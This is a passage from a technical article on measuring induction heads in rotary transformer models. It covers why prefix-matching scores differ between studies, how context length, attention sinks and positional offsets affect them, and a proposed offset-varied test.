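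Normalisation can't explain the difference between the two studies' scores, because a perfect head scores 1 in both. For the four-copy input, this is confirmed by the pseudo-code of Bansal and colleagues, whose method Crosbie and Shutova follow. Mistakenly halving or doubling the scores in one study also wouldn't turn a few high scores and many low ones into a narrow band around 0.34.

A start token can't explain it either. Without one, the first random token would probably become the attention sink. That token doesn't follow another token, so it is never a correct target, and attention on it can only lower the score.

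The choice of tokens could affect the scores, since models may handle familiar tokens better. Penzai used digits because Gemma tends to do poorly on token sequences drawn uniformly at random. Crosbie and Shutova left out the most common 4% of tokens, while Bajaj and colleagues used only common ones. Neither paper tests the same model on both kinds of token, so the size of this effect is unknown.

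Bajaj and colleagues also write that their analysis used only 500 frequent words. If they drew the 1,000 tokens from these, each word would appear about twice per copy, which would lower the scores of good induction heads.

They probably did not average only the best heads either. That could produce a mean of 0.34, but they plot every head and describe most scores as similar.

There is a further problem with the reported averages, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Llama-3-8B. A head in the first layer can't do prefix matching, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. On random tokens, it has no reason to prefer the correct target over any of the other thousand or more tokens, unless it happens to attend exactly 999 tokens back. The 32 first-layer heads of Llama-3.1-8B should therefore score close to zero. Even if the other 992 heads all had exactly the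 same score, a mean of 0.34 would then require a standard deviation of at least

$$\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.061,$$

but the reported value is 0.05. The mismatch is larger for the base version of Mistral-7B, where the minimum would be 0.097 and the reported value is 0.06. The values for Qwen and Gemma are compatible with this limit.

The standard deviation might measure something other than the spread across heads, such as variation between test sequences, but that would not explain the high mean. Most likely, the published values are not plain averages of attention weights, perhaps because the code rescaled them or selected entries other than those in the formula. Running the code on Llama-3-8B with both inputs would settle this.

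Until then, the count from Crosbie and Shutova is the better guide to what most heads score. It fits the Penzai result for Gemma 7B, and it doesn't require first-layer heads to do something they can't. The evidence that a few heads score very high is stronger, since such heads appear in Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B and Gemma 7B despite the different inputs. The share of heads above a value like 0.3 is less certain and may change with the length of the copies and the choice of tokens.

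## Why can a working induction head get a low score?

Each attention weight in the prefix-matching score depends on every other token in the context as well as on the match. A head can therefore pick out the right token at every position and still score 0.2, because most of its attention goes to other tokens. On the repeated-random-token test, this happens mainly when the context contains too many other tokens, or when the head keeps much of its attention on the sink, divides it among several earlier copies, or has other functions besides induction.

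### Dilution by context length

Suppose the match has an attention logit of 6 and every other token has a logit of 0. With n keys in total, softmax gives the match a weight of

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + (n-1)}, \qquad e^{6} \approx 403.$$

The attention weight on the matching token is 403/(403 + 99) = 0.80 among 100 keys and 403/(403 + 1,999) = 0.17 among 2,000 keys. In both cases the match gets 403 times as much attention as any other single token, but in the longer context the other tokens together get more attention than the match.

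These are roughly the weights at the end of a test with two copies of a sequence of 50 or 1,000 tokens. The scores, averaged over the whole second copy, would be 0.84 for the short sequence and 0.22 for the long one. A study that counted heads above 0.3 would include this head with the short sequence and miss it with the long one.

The head would need a match logit of about 9 to keep a weight of 0.80 among 2,000 keys, and about 0.7 more each time the context doubles. If a head's logits can't grow like this, its attention must eventually spread out. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) presents this dispersion as a general property of softmax.

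The calculation assumes that the other logits are all equal, but real ones vary, and the highest take the most weight from the match because softmax exponentiates them. If the other logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the match's weight falls to about 0.36 among 100 keys and 0.03 among 2,000. If most of the other logits are far below zero, extra tokens hardly lower the match's weight.

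*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested how much the content of the extra tokens matters. Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to retrieve a code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher up to 32,000 tokens when the surrounding text was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when similar sentences about other codes filled the same space. Across the five models, the heads that normally attended most to the correct code gave it 0.51 to 0.77 of their attention in a short context, but 0.17 to 0.31 among the similar sentences.

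Most of the damage came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. A random-token test without duplicate tokens contains no such contradictions, so dilution there may be milder than the equal-logit calculation suggests. However, a model can stay accurate despite a large drop in attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prediction loss stayed near zero until attention on the code fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual value. A head's score could likewise fall by half without visibly changing the model's predictions.

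At much greater lengths, the number of tokens does seem to matter. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies softmax dispersion as the cause of retrieval failures in contexts approaching a million tokens. One remedy it studies multiplies the attention logits by a constant times the logarithm of the corpus size, which is the kind of growth the calculation above requires. The two findings are compatible, since a million tokens is about 30 times Liu's longest context and would require the match logit to be another 3.4 higher.

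*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) includes a more direct test, on random sequences shown twice. Its conventional 1.7-billion-parameter models, which use RoPE, copied less well as the sequences grew. With 2,048 tokens in total, the full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 on the second copy. Guessing uniformly would have given 10.8, so the model did worse than chance, although it had trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens. A low score at this length may therefore correctly indicate that the heads no longer work. Longer copies also move the target further back, so this result doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of distance.

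### Attention on the sink

If the 100-key example also has a sink with a logit of 7, the match's weight falls from 0.80 to

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 99 + e^{7}} \approx \frac{403}{403 + 99 + 1097} \approx 0.25.$$

The sink receives 0.69 of the attention, which lowers the head's score by more than two thirds. The ratio of attention on the match to attention on each ordinary token is the same as before.

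Attending to the sink is normal for an induction head. Even the idealised head in Redwood Research's replication attended to the first token. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, trained two-layer models on an induction task in which most tokens were random. At the random positions, some second-layer heads put over 90% of their attention on the first token. Such heads were more common when the attention function made positive weights add up to one, as softmax does. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports similar behaviour in heads that perform a more abstract kind of induction, mostly at positions that don't matter for the task.

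*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) suggests why a head might still attend to the sink on the repeated-random-token test, even though every token in the second copy has a match. In the small transformer the paper constructs, the start token acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations, which keeps the model from relying too much on a few real ones. A single earlier occurrence is weak evidence, so some attention stays on the start token.

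In the example, the sink receives e⁷/e⁶ ≈ 2.7 times as much attention as one match. With the same number of keys, two matches would together receive 0.40 of the attention and three would receive 0.50. If the experimenter sums the weights on all matches, the head would therefore score about 0.39 on four copies but 0.25 on two. It is unclear whether heads in large models use the sink this way, but comparing their scores in the second, third and fourth copies would easily test this.

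### Scoring without the sink

An experimenter can correct for the sink by dividing the attention on the match by all the attention that doesn't go to the sink:

$$\frac{a_{\text{match}}}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}} = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.80.$$

This restores the value that the head would have had without a sink. It doesn't correct for dilution, as the table shows.

| Ordinary keys | Sink | Attention on match | Attention on sink | Match after correction |
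|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| 100 | logit 7 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | none | 0.17 | – | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | logit 7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Correcting the score for the attention sink is reasonable when the goal is to identify what pattern a head detects. The sink adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the corrected score describes where that output comes from.

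But the correction doesn't account for how much the head writes. A head that puts 0.98 of its attention on the sink, 0.016 on the match and 0.004 on everything else also has a corrected score of 0.80, although it gives the match only about a sixteenth as much attention as the head in the example. Unless its values or output matrix are unusually large, it contributes very little to copying, so its low raw score is more useful than its corrected one.

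Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, provides some evidence on how common such idle heads are by measuring all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on the text of novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, but the median head put at least 90% of its attention there at only 3.8% of positions, and only a quarter of heads did so at more than 22.6% of positions. Most heads are therefore rarely idle on ordinary text, although this could be different on random tokens.

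Oskin also tested whether attention on the sink has the same effect as attention on ordinary tokens. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed the model's predictions more than removing the head. This supports treating sink attention separately instead of counting it as a failure to find the match.

Experimenters also have to decide how to average the corrected score. Suppose a head puts 0.20 of its attention on the sink and 0.10 on the match at one position, and 0.99 on the sink and 0.009 on the match at another. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.90, which average 0.51. If the attention is summed over both positions first, the match receives 0.109 of the 0.81 that didn't go to the sink, for a score of 0.13. Summing first is safer because it gives little weight to positions where nearly all the attention goes to the sink. Reporting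 the raw score and the sink's share alongside the corrected score would reveal the remaining problem cases.

The census of Mistral-7B treated the start token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the attention in its window as sinks, and excluded them. On a test with 50-token copies, excluding the first 64 positions would remove every correct target, so excluding only the start token is a better default.

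Some published scores may not correct for the attention sink, even though they are described as normalized. Yin and Steinhardt describe their score as "normalized by total attention mass". Since the attention weights at each position already add up to one, this presumably just divides by the number of positions and doesn't remove the sink's effect.

### Leaving out the start token

Leaving out the start token to remove the sink can make the scores worse. Olsson and colleagues note that, without a start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real data got "anomalously low scores" on their test sequences. They don't say how many heads this affected or by how much.

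A working induction head can get a low score when the test sequence has no start token, probably because an ordinary token must then serve as the sink that absorbs spare attention. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the start token's vector was 614 times as long as the median token's vector by layer 2. If the first random token becomes the sink, it no longer behaves like the other tokens in the test. If no token fully takes over, heads may spread their spare attention over poor matches.

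*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives some support for the second possibility. A small transformer trained without a start token distributed its attention over full and partial matches, while the version constructed with one attended sharply to exact matches. This evidence is indirect, because a model that never had a start token may have learned to do without it. For a model trained with one, the safest choice is to include it in the test and measure how much attention it receives. Researchers should also check that the tokenizer added it.

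### Attention divided among several copies

When a sequence appears more than twice, induction heads differ in which earlier copies they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and inspected the induction heads in layer 15. One head mostly attended to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another to all of them about equally. A fourth also covered all the repetitions, but attended to the tokens around each correct target as well as the target itself.

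The table shows what idealised versions of the first three heads would score over copies two to seven. Each idealised head puts all its attention on correct targets.

| Head attends to | Score counting only the latest copy | Score summing over all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All copies equally | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| First copy | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Summing over all copies, or using only two, corrects the low scores of these heads but not of the fourth. If the fourth head split its attention equally among the target and its two neighbours, it would score about 0.33 with any number of copies.

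Which earlier copy a head attends to can also depend on the content. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words in the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it, which makes sense because the scrambled copy no longer predicted what came next. They also presented three different scrambled versions of the phrase in mixed order, and most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the matching version. A score that expected equal attention to every earlier occurrence of a word would penalise these heads for favouring the copies that better predict the next word. These results come from one phrase and a few heads in one model, so they show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

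The predictions of larger models are also consistent with divided attention. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, repeated one token throughout a prompt, with a different random token after it each time. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B all raised the probabilities of several tokens that had followed it. Mistral was biased towards the later ones, while Gemma's bias changed with the number of repetitions. Because these are outputs of whole models, they could also come from a mixture of heads that each attend mainly to one copy.

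### Heads that do several things

A head may also divide its attention because induction is only one of its functions. Suppose there are 100 keys, and the match and the previous token both have a logit of 6 while the rest have a logit of 0. The match then gets 0.45 of the attention. If three other tokens have the same logit as the match, it gets 0.24. Removing the sink from the score doesn't correct for this, because the competing tokens are ordinary ones that the head reads from.

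Oskin's census suggests that mixed heads are the norm. It recorded attention from 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. Excluding attention to sinks, it divided each head's attention among twelve operations according to where the attention landed, such as the previous token, the start of a sentence, or the token after the last occurrence of the current one. The table combines some of these operations.

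| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Other tokens up to 64 back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back (not one of the twelve) | 17.3% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching an internal state from the middle layers | 1.7% |
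| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed, and the other 1,005 were diffuse. The median head's largest operation received 23% of its non-sink attention. These labels depend partly on how fine the categories are. Counting distant function words as an operation reduces the number of diffuse heads to 932, and merging the operations into four broad families makes 191 heads nearly pure, all of them local.

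The 1,005 heads would not necessarily score low on random tokens. In a novel, the current word often has no earlier occurrence, or the word that followed it last time is a poor guide to the next one, so a head that can perform induction may not do so. In the repeated-random-token test, every position in the second copy has a useful match, and there are no sentences or matching brackets to attend to.

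The small share for induction is also compatible with a few strong heads. If all heads had equal amounts of non-sink attention, 1.7% of the total would equal all the non-sink attention of about 17 heads. One head in layer 18 put about half of its non-sink attention on tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and another in the same layer put about 31% there. The induction categories in the table count only the most recent earlier occurrence, so they can miss heads that attend to the token after an older one.

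The census does imply that local attention competes with other attention in many heads. More than half of the non-sink attention stayed within 64 tokens. Some of this local attention depends on position alone, so it probably continues when the tokens are random. An induction head that also attends to nearby tokens would then score lower than its usefulness for copying suggests.

The score also averages over positions, which can hide different behaviors. A head that puts all its attention on the match for 30% of tokens and none for the rest scores 0.30, the same as a head that puts 0.30 of its attention on every match. The first head might handle only certain kinds of token, while the second might have a strong attention sink. The published average doesn't distinguish them, but a histogram of the individual attention weights would.

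### Can many small scores add up?

Heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so weak heads can in principle combine into a strong effect. Suppose 20 heads each give the match 0.05 of their attention and spread the rest evenly over 99 other tokens. Their attention sums to 1.0 on the match and about 0.19 on each other token. If full attention from one head would raise a token's output logit by 5, the 20 heads together raise the match's logit by 5 and each other token's by about 1, although none of them would pass a cut-off of 0.1. This effect depends on the heads copying the tokens they attend to, and on their errors not falling on the same wrong tokens.

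The clearest experimental evidence comes from small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a model in which many heads learned induction. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only 1%, because the others could together replace it. Removing all the induction heads except the strongest had a similar effect. But several of the others were also strong induction heads, so this doesn't show that heads with scores near zero matter.

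*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It used the weights of GPT-2 small to group the model's heads into communities, then measured how much better the model predicted a random 128-token block the second time it appeared. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of this improvement. Doing the same to the whole 30-head community that contained them removed 94.7%, while random groups of the same size from the same layers typically removed about 2%. Each of the other 25 heads had almost no effect when replaced alone.

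Some of these 25 heads may do induction weakly, but others may support it in other ways. Previous-token heads, for example, are essential to induction and should have low prefix-matching scores. The result therefore shows that a list of high-scoring heads leaves out much of what copying needs, but it doesn't show that the missing heads are weak induction heads. GPT-2 also doesn't use RoPE. Wang repeated the experiment on models up to Pythia-2.8B, which uses RoPE, but in the larger models a community could include more than half of a layer's heads, so the groups were much less specific.

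Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that heads with middling scores contribute in rotary models. The conventional models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* had 13 to 15 heads that scored above 0.3 on a 128-token test. Versions with a built-in copying module had only four but copied better, which suggests that conventional models spread copying across more heads than the task requires.

There is less evidence for heads further down the ranking. In Mistral-7B, 107 heads gave the token after an earlier match at least three times the attention they usually give at that distance, so a weak preference for induction is fairly common. *Beyond Semantics* tested the effect of removing up to 100 high-scoring heads on the probability of the tokens that had followed the repeated one. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced the probability more than removing random heads did. The effect generally grew as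 more heads were removed, but the largest difference in probability was only about 0.0002.

A better test would keep the strongest heads and remove only those that score between, say, 0.05 and 0.3. A comparison run would instead remove an equal number of heads with scores near zero from the same layers. Both runs should keep the previous-token heads. If copying got worse only when the low-scoring induction heads were removed, that would show that they contribute to copying despite their small scores.

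## How does the distance between the two copies affect the score?

The repeated-random-token test measures a head's attention at very few distances. With two copies of N tokens, it covers only the offset N − 1. Olsson and colleagues' original protocol, with four copies of 25 tokens, covers three offsets, with half of the matching weights at 24, a third at 49 and a sixth at 74.

RoPE makes the attention logit depend on the offset, so a score measured at one distance may not hold at another. To derive the possible errors, split the logit for a token at offset Δ into two parts. Let p(Δ) be the logit that the head gives to any token at that distance, whatever the token is, and let m(Δ) be the amount that a match adds. If the content of the other tokens makes no difference, softmax gives the correct target a weight of

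$$\frac{e^{\,p(N-1)+m(N-1)}}{e^{\,p(N-1)+m(N-1)}+\sum_{\delta\neq N-1}e^{\,p(\delta)}}.$$

The score includes the match term m only at offset N − 1, where it is added to p. A head that usually finds matches, because its m is large at most distances, still gets a low score if m is small at N − 1. A head with a large p(N − 1) gets a high score even if it has no m and so never compares tokens.

### Matches that depend on distance

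Suppose a head matches tokens through a single rotary plane that turns once every 64 tokens, and a perfect match adds 8 cos(2πΔ/64) to the logit, where Δ is the offset between query and key. At offset 64, the plane has made a full turn, so the match adds the full 8. It adds about 0.8 at offset 49 and −8 at offset 32. If the other 99 keys in the context all have logits of zero, the match receives 0.97 of the attention at offset 64, 0.02 at offset 49 and almost none at offset 32.

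This head would be classed as an excellent induction head in a test with two copies of 65 tokens, but rejected in a test with two copies of 50. In the original protocol, its match logits at offsets 24, 49 and 74 would be −5.7, 0.8 and 4.4. It would attend strongly to its target only in the fourth copy, and its summed score would be about 0.18.

Real heads use many planes, which softens the effect. The table gives the match's logit for three hypothetical heads, each scaled to reach 8 at offset zero. The first is the head just described. The other two are from a model with a RoPE base of 500,000. One spreads the match equally over all 64 planes, and the other spreads it equally over the 16 slowest.

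| Offset | One plane, period 64 | All 64 planes | Slowest 16 planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −8.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 49 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 999 | −6.2 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

With all 64 planes, the terms drift out of phase as the offset grows, starting with the fastest-rotating ones, so the logit falls gradually. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives this decline more generally and finds it roughly logarithmic in the distance.

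A plane supports a match reliably only while it has turned by less than about one radian. Using this rule, Oskin counts 39 of Mistral-7B's 64 planes as usable at 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 tokens, and 15 at 32,000 tokens, the limit of the model's trained range.

Even a gradual decline can change a score. If a context has 2,000 keys and every logit except the match's is zero, the head that uses all 64 planes would give the match 0.08 of its attention at offset 49 and 0.02 at offset 999. The number of competing tokens is the same in both cases, so distance alone causes the drop. The head that uses only the slowest planes would give the match 0.60 at both offsets, and its match logit would still be 7.2 at an offset of 20,000.

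### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the token 49 positions back scores 0.6 on two copies of 50 tokens but close to zero on two copies of 60. Replacing the second copy with new tokens wouldn't change its attention, so the 0.6 is not evidence of matching.

Cheng and colleagues averaged each head's attention at fixed offsets over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. In Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report heads that averaged at least 0.1 at offsets below five. They also found diagonal stripes at offsets above 1,000, but these averaged only about 0.001. Attention spread evenly over the context would average about 0.0004 there, so the preference is real but far too weak to look like induction.

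Purely positional attention is thus mainly a problem for tests with very short copies. In Oskin's measurements on novels, the average head gives about 2.6% of its non-sink attention to each token two to eight positions back, but only about 0.26% to each token 17 to 64 positions back. If random tokens give a similar pattern, a test with 8-token copies, whose correct target is seven tokens back, picks up roughly ten times as much local attention as a test with 50-token copies.

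A model could also copy by position without a fixed offset, by counting from markers around the text to work out how far back the corresponding token is, then attending there. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with RoPE can't copy all binary strings of up to five tokens, because the distance to the source depends on the length of the string. Two layers are enough to copy them. When the researchers trained a small two-layer model to copy binary strings, its attention suggested a mixture of counting from the markers and matching the surrounding tokens.

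A head that copied by counting would score high at many copy lengths N, so varying N wouldn't distinguish it from an induction head. Such a head would have little to count from in random tokens without markers, which is a good reason not to put a line break or other separator between the copies.

Large models seem to rely heavily on matching. Wen and colleagues asked three frontier models to copy long strings built from a short repeated block, with some tokens flipped at random. Accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed identical. Identical blocks make matching ambiguous, but they wouldn't affect a model that only counted positions. The experiment tested whole models, so it doesn't rule out individual heads that use position.

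### Layers with a sliding window

In layers with sliding-window attention, no head can attend to the earlier copy if it is too far back, because each position attends only to the latest W positions, including itself. The formula in *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) shows that the largest possible offset is W − 1. Two copies of N tokens can test such a layer only if N is no larger than W.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7.4-billion-parameter model in which 27 of the 32 layers have a window of 128 tokens and the other five attend to the full context. With 32 heads per layer, 864 of the model's 1,024 heads can't attend more than 127 tokens back. Two copies of 50 tokens fit within this window, but the 1,000-token copies that Bajaj and colleagues used would give all 864 heads a score of exactly zero. That score is correct for copying from 999 tokens back, but the heads may still perform induction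 within their window.

A window also limits dilution. In the earlier example, the match had a logit of 6, all other tokens had a logit of 0, and the match got only 0.17 of the attention among 2,000 keys. With a 128-token window, it would get 0.76 in any context longer than that. The same score can therefore reflect a much stronger match in a full-attention layer than in a windowed one.

The start token also soon leaves the window, so it can't remain the attention sink. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines windowed and full-attention layers and uses a learned sink bias, which lets a head give little or no attention to any token. The head's weights on actual tokens can therefore add up to less than one. The rest goes to the sink, so the correction for sink attention works here too.

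### Do strong induction heads depend on distance?

No published study appears to have measured the prefix-matching scores of individual heads across many offsets in a large rotary model. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that strong induction heads depend only weakly on distance.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measured this dependence directly from the weights. For each offset Δ, let G(Δ) be the head's query and key matrices multiplied together with the RoPE rotation between them. G(0) is the product without any rotation. Bento defines

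$$\rho = \operatorname*{average}_{\Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots}\ \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2},$$

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries, and the offsets run up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head's logits don't depend on the offset at any of these distances, whatever the input. In the simplest case of a head with one plane, the ratio at offset Δ is 2 − 2 cos(θΔ), where θ is the plane's rate of rotation. It is near zero for a plane that has hardly turned and reaches 4 after half a turn.

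Bento then compared ρ with prefix-matching scores in four rotary models. The correlations are rank correlations over all heads in a model.

| Model | Correlation between ρ and score | Where the ten highest-scoring heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The highest-scoring heads thus tend to have weights that depend little on distance. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The claim that it is necessary is too strong, partly because the scores came from repeated random sequences, which normally test only one or a few offsets. An induction head that worked only at other distances would have a high ρ and a low score, so the test would miss it and the negative correlation between ρ and score would become stronger.

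The circularity is only partial, because ρ doesn't depend on the test. If the high-scoring heads had been tuned to the distance used in the test, their ρ should have been high. The correlation is therefore good evidence about the heads the standard test finds, but not about how many others it misses.

Differences between layers could also explain part of the correlation. First-layer heads can't perform induction, and some of them attend by position, which would produce a negative correlation even if the later layers showed none. Bento doesn't report correlations within layers. The result for Mistral-7B is also fairly imprecise, because the lowest 30% of its heads includes about 300.

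Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the rotary sine terms from the attention logits of one head at a time in Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, the edit that most damaged the prediction of repeated tokens was to one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Llama-3-8B, that edit raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.91. For 92% to 99% of heads, the edit changed the loss by less than 0.01.

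This suggests that the previous-token head depends more on the rotation than any other part of the induction circuit. However, it doesn't rule out induction heads that depend on distance. Removing the sine terms wouldn't affect the one-plane head in the example above, because its match depends on distance only through a cosine.

Oskin tested how well Mistral-7B could retrieve a seven-digit code from a long document when distant tokens had the wrong positions. Even with every distant token assigned the same position, the model retrieved the code in all 7,500 trials. The task resembles induction because the question named the code by a word that also appeared beside it. In a separate test, Oskin kept only the 15 slowest rotary planes, which take about 250,000 tokens or more to turn once, for tokens more than 1,024 positions back. The prediction loss rose by just 0.032 nats.

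Keeping the 15 fastest planes instead raised the loss by 6.85 nats, but it also nearly eliminated the attention sink, whose share of attention fell from 0.459 to 0.0005. The increase may have come from removing the sink rather than from losing distant matches.

When Oskin shifted distant tokens by up to 64 positions, 391 of the model's 1,024 heads showed essentially no change, and the most sensitive heads were concentrated in layer 1. Oskin didn't report which of the insensitive heads were induction heads. The retrieval results were also measured on the whole model, where some heads could have compensated for others.

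Results are similar for retrieval heads, which attend to the fact that answers a question. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) set the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions in these heads to zero, and recall fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left recall at 0.98. The slow dimensions mattered more in all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Bayram notes that retrieval heads and induction heads need not be the same heads.

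Another approach is to rearrange the input and see whether the attention follows the tokens. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, call a head positional if its attention stays at the same positions when the tokens move, and symbolic if its attention moves with them. They trained small rotary models on tasks that required one behaviour or the other, and showed theoretically and experimentally that symbolic mechanisms work better on longer inputs. A head that copies over many distances should therefore be symbolic. To test an induction head this way, the experimenter would have to move A and B together, because the match depends on the token before B.

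This evidence makes it likely that the strongest induction heads in large rotary models work over a wide range of distances, but there is much less evidence about weaker heads. A fixed-offset test is most likely to miss heads that use many planes, whose scores would fall gradually with distance, and none of these studies measured how common such heads are.

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Li, Benna and colleagues (2024) plotted attention around the earlier occurrence of the current token. They found that induction heads in GPT-2 small also attend to neighbouring tokens, especially later ones. The copies stayed the same distance apart, so although the plots look similar to an offset sweep, they show how sharply a head selects its target and not how far away the target can be.

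*'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post about a two-layer model, varied the distance. The context contained A B and later A C, and ended with another A. The model predicted B and C about equally when both were far away, but favoured C when the second A was within four tokens of the end. The head's preference for recent tokens remained even without position embeddings. The author attributes this to earlier heads averaging over more tokens at later positions, which shortens their output vectors. A score can therefore vary with distance for reasons unrelated to RoPE.

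### An offset-varied test

Measuring a head at many distances requires only a small change to the standard test. Random filler tokens go between the copies, so the offset no longer depends on the copy length alone. With copies of N tokens and a gap of g tokens, the correct target is N + g − 1 tokens back. One version of the test has these steps:

1. Fix the context at a start token followed by 2,048 random tokens, all different.
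2. Draw a copy length N, for example between 16 and 128, and a gap g.
3. Make the last N tokens a copy of the N tokens that begin N + g positions earlier.
4. Run the model and record the attention from each token in the second copy, except the last, to its correct target.
5. Replace the first copy with new random tokens, run the model again, and record the attention between the same pairs of positions.
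6. Subtract the second set of weights from the first, and average the differences at each offset over many sequences.

The result is a curve of the score against distance,

$$D(\Delta) = \operatorname{average}\bigl[a_{i,\,i-\Delta}^{\text{repeated}} - a_{i,\,i-\Delta}^{\text{unrepeated}}\bigr].$$

The head that always attends 49 tokens back now scores zero at every offset, because its attention is the same in both runs.

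The second copy is always at the end of the context, so the number of competing tokens stays nearly constant while the distance changes. With 32-token copies, the offset can range from 31 to 2,015. The target still moves towards the start of the context as the offset grows, and the blog post's result shows that this could affect the score on its own. A second series could keep the first copy near the start and move the second copy. This would hold the target's position constant, but the number of competing tokens would grow with the distance.

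Sampling N and g separately also makes it possible to distinguish the effect of distance from that of match length. An offset of 99 can come from 100-token copies with no gap or from 20-token copies with an 80-token gap. If a head scores much higher with the longer copies, it probably needs a longer match.

The offsets should not all be powers of two. The one-plane head in the example has a match logit of 8 at offsets 64, 128, 256 and 512, so a test at those distances would find no variation. Random offsets within each range avoid this. A few runs at adjacent offsets, such as 45 to 55, would show whether the fast planes matter.

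The baseline should use random tokens too. Cheng and colleagues found that fixed-offset attention was usually at least as strong on random tokens as on ordinary documents, so a baseline from ordinary text might subtract too little.

Subtraction is easy to interpret, but it doesn't fully separate position from matching. Suppose a head attends over 100 keys. It gives any token at a certain offset a logit of 3, a match adds 5, and all other logits are zero. The target at that offset receives 0.97 of the attention with the match and 0.17 without it, a difference of 0.80. A head with the same match strength but no preference for that offset would have a difference of 0.59.

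Comparing log-odds solves this. The log-odds of the attention a on the target are ln(a/(1 − a)), and for both heads they differ by exactly 5 between the repeated and unrepeated runs. This difference equals the match term m(Δ), provided that the other logits are the same in both runs. It measures how strongly the head responds to the match, while the subtracted score measures how much attention the match gains.

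Oskin's census instead divided a head's attention to a token by its usual attention at the same distance. One head in layer 18 of Mistral-7B gave about 21 times its usual attention to a token that followed a one-token match, and about 176 times after a two-token match. A ratio reveals weak preferences well, but it can exaggerate their importance. A head whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 20 but still contributes almost nothing.

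Li's toy experiments suggest another kind of input. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and followed it 90% of the time. The same pairs recur at irregular distances, so a head can't succeed by always attending a fixed number of tokens back. One run covers many distances, but a token may have several earlier occurrences, some followed by a token that breaks the rule, so results from two copies separated by a gap are easier to interpret.

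### Mean, maximum or range?

A curve for every head is too much to list, so most researchers would want to reduce each curve to a single number. The table shows how this could go wrong for four hypothetical heads.

| Head | Offset 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | Mean | Maximum | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fading | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
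| Tuned to one distance | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

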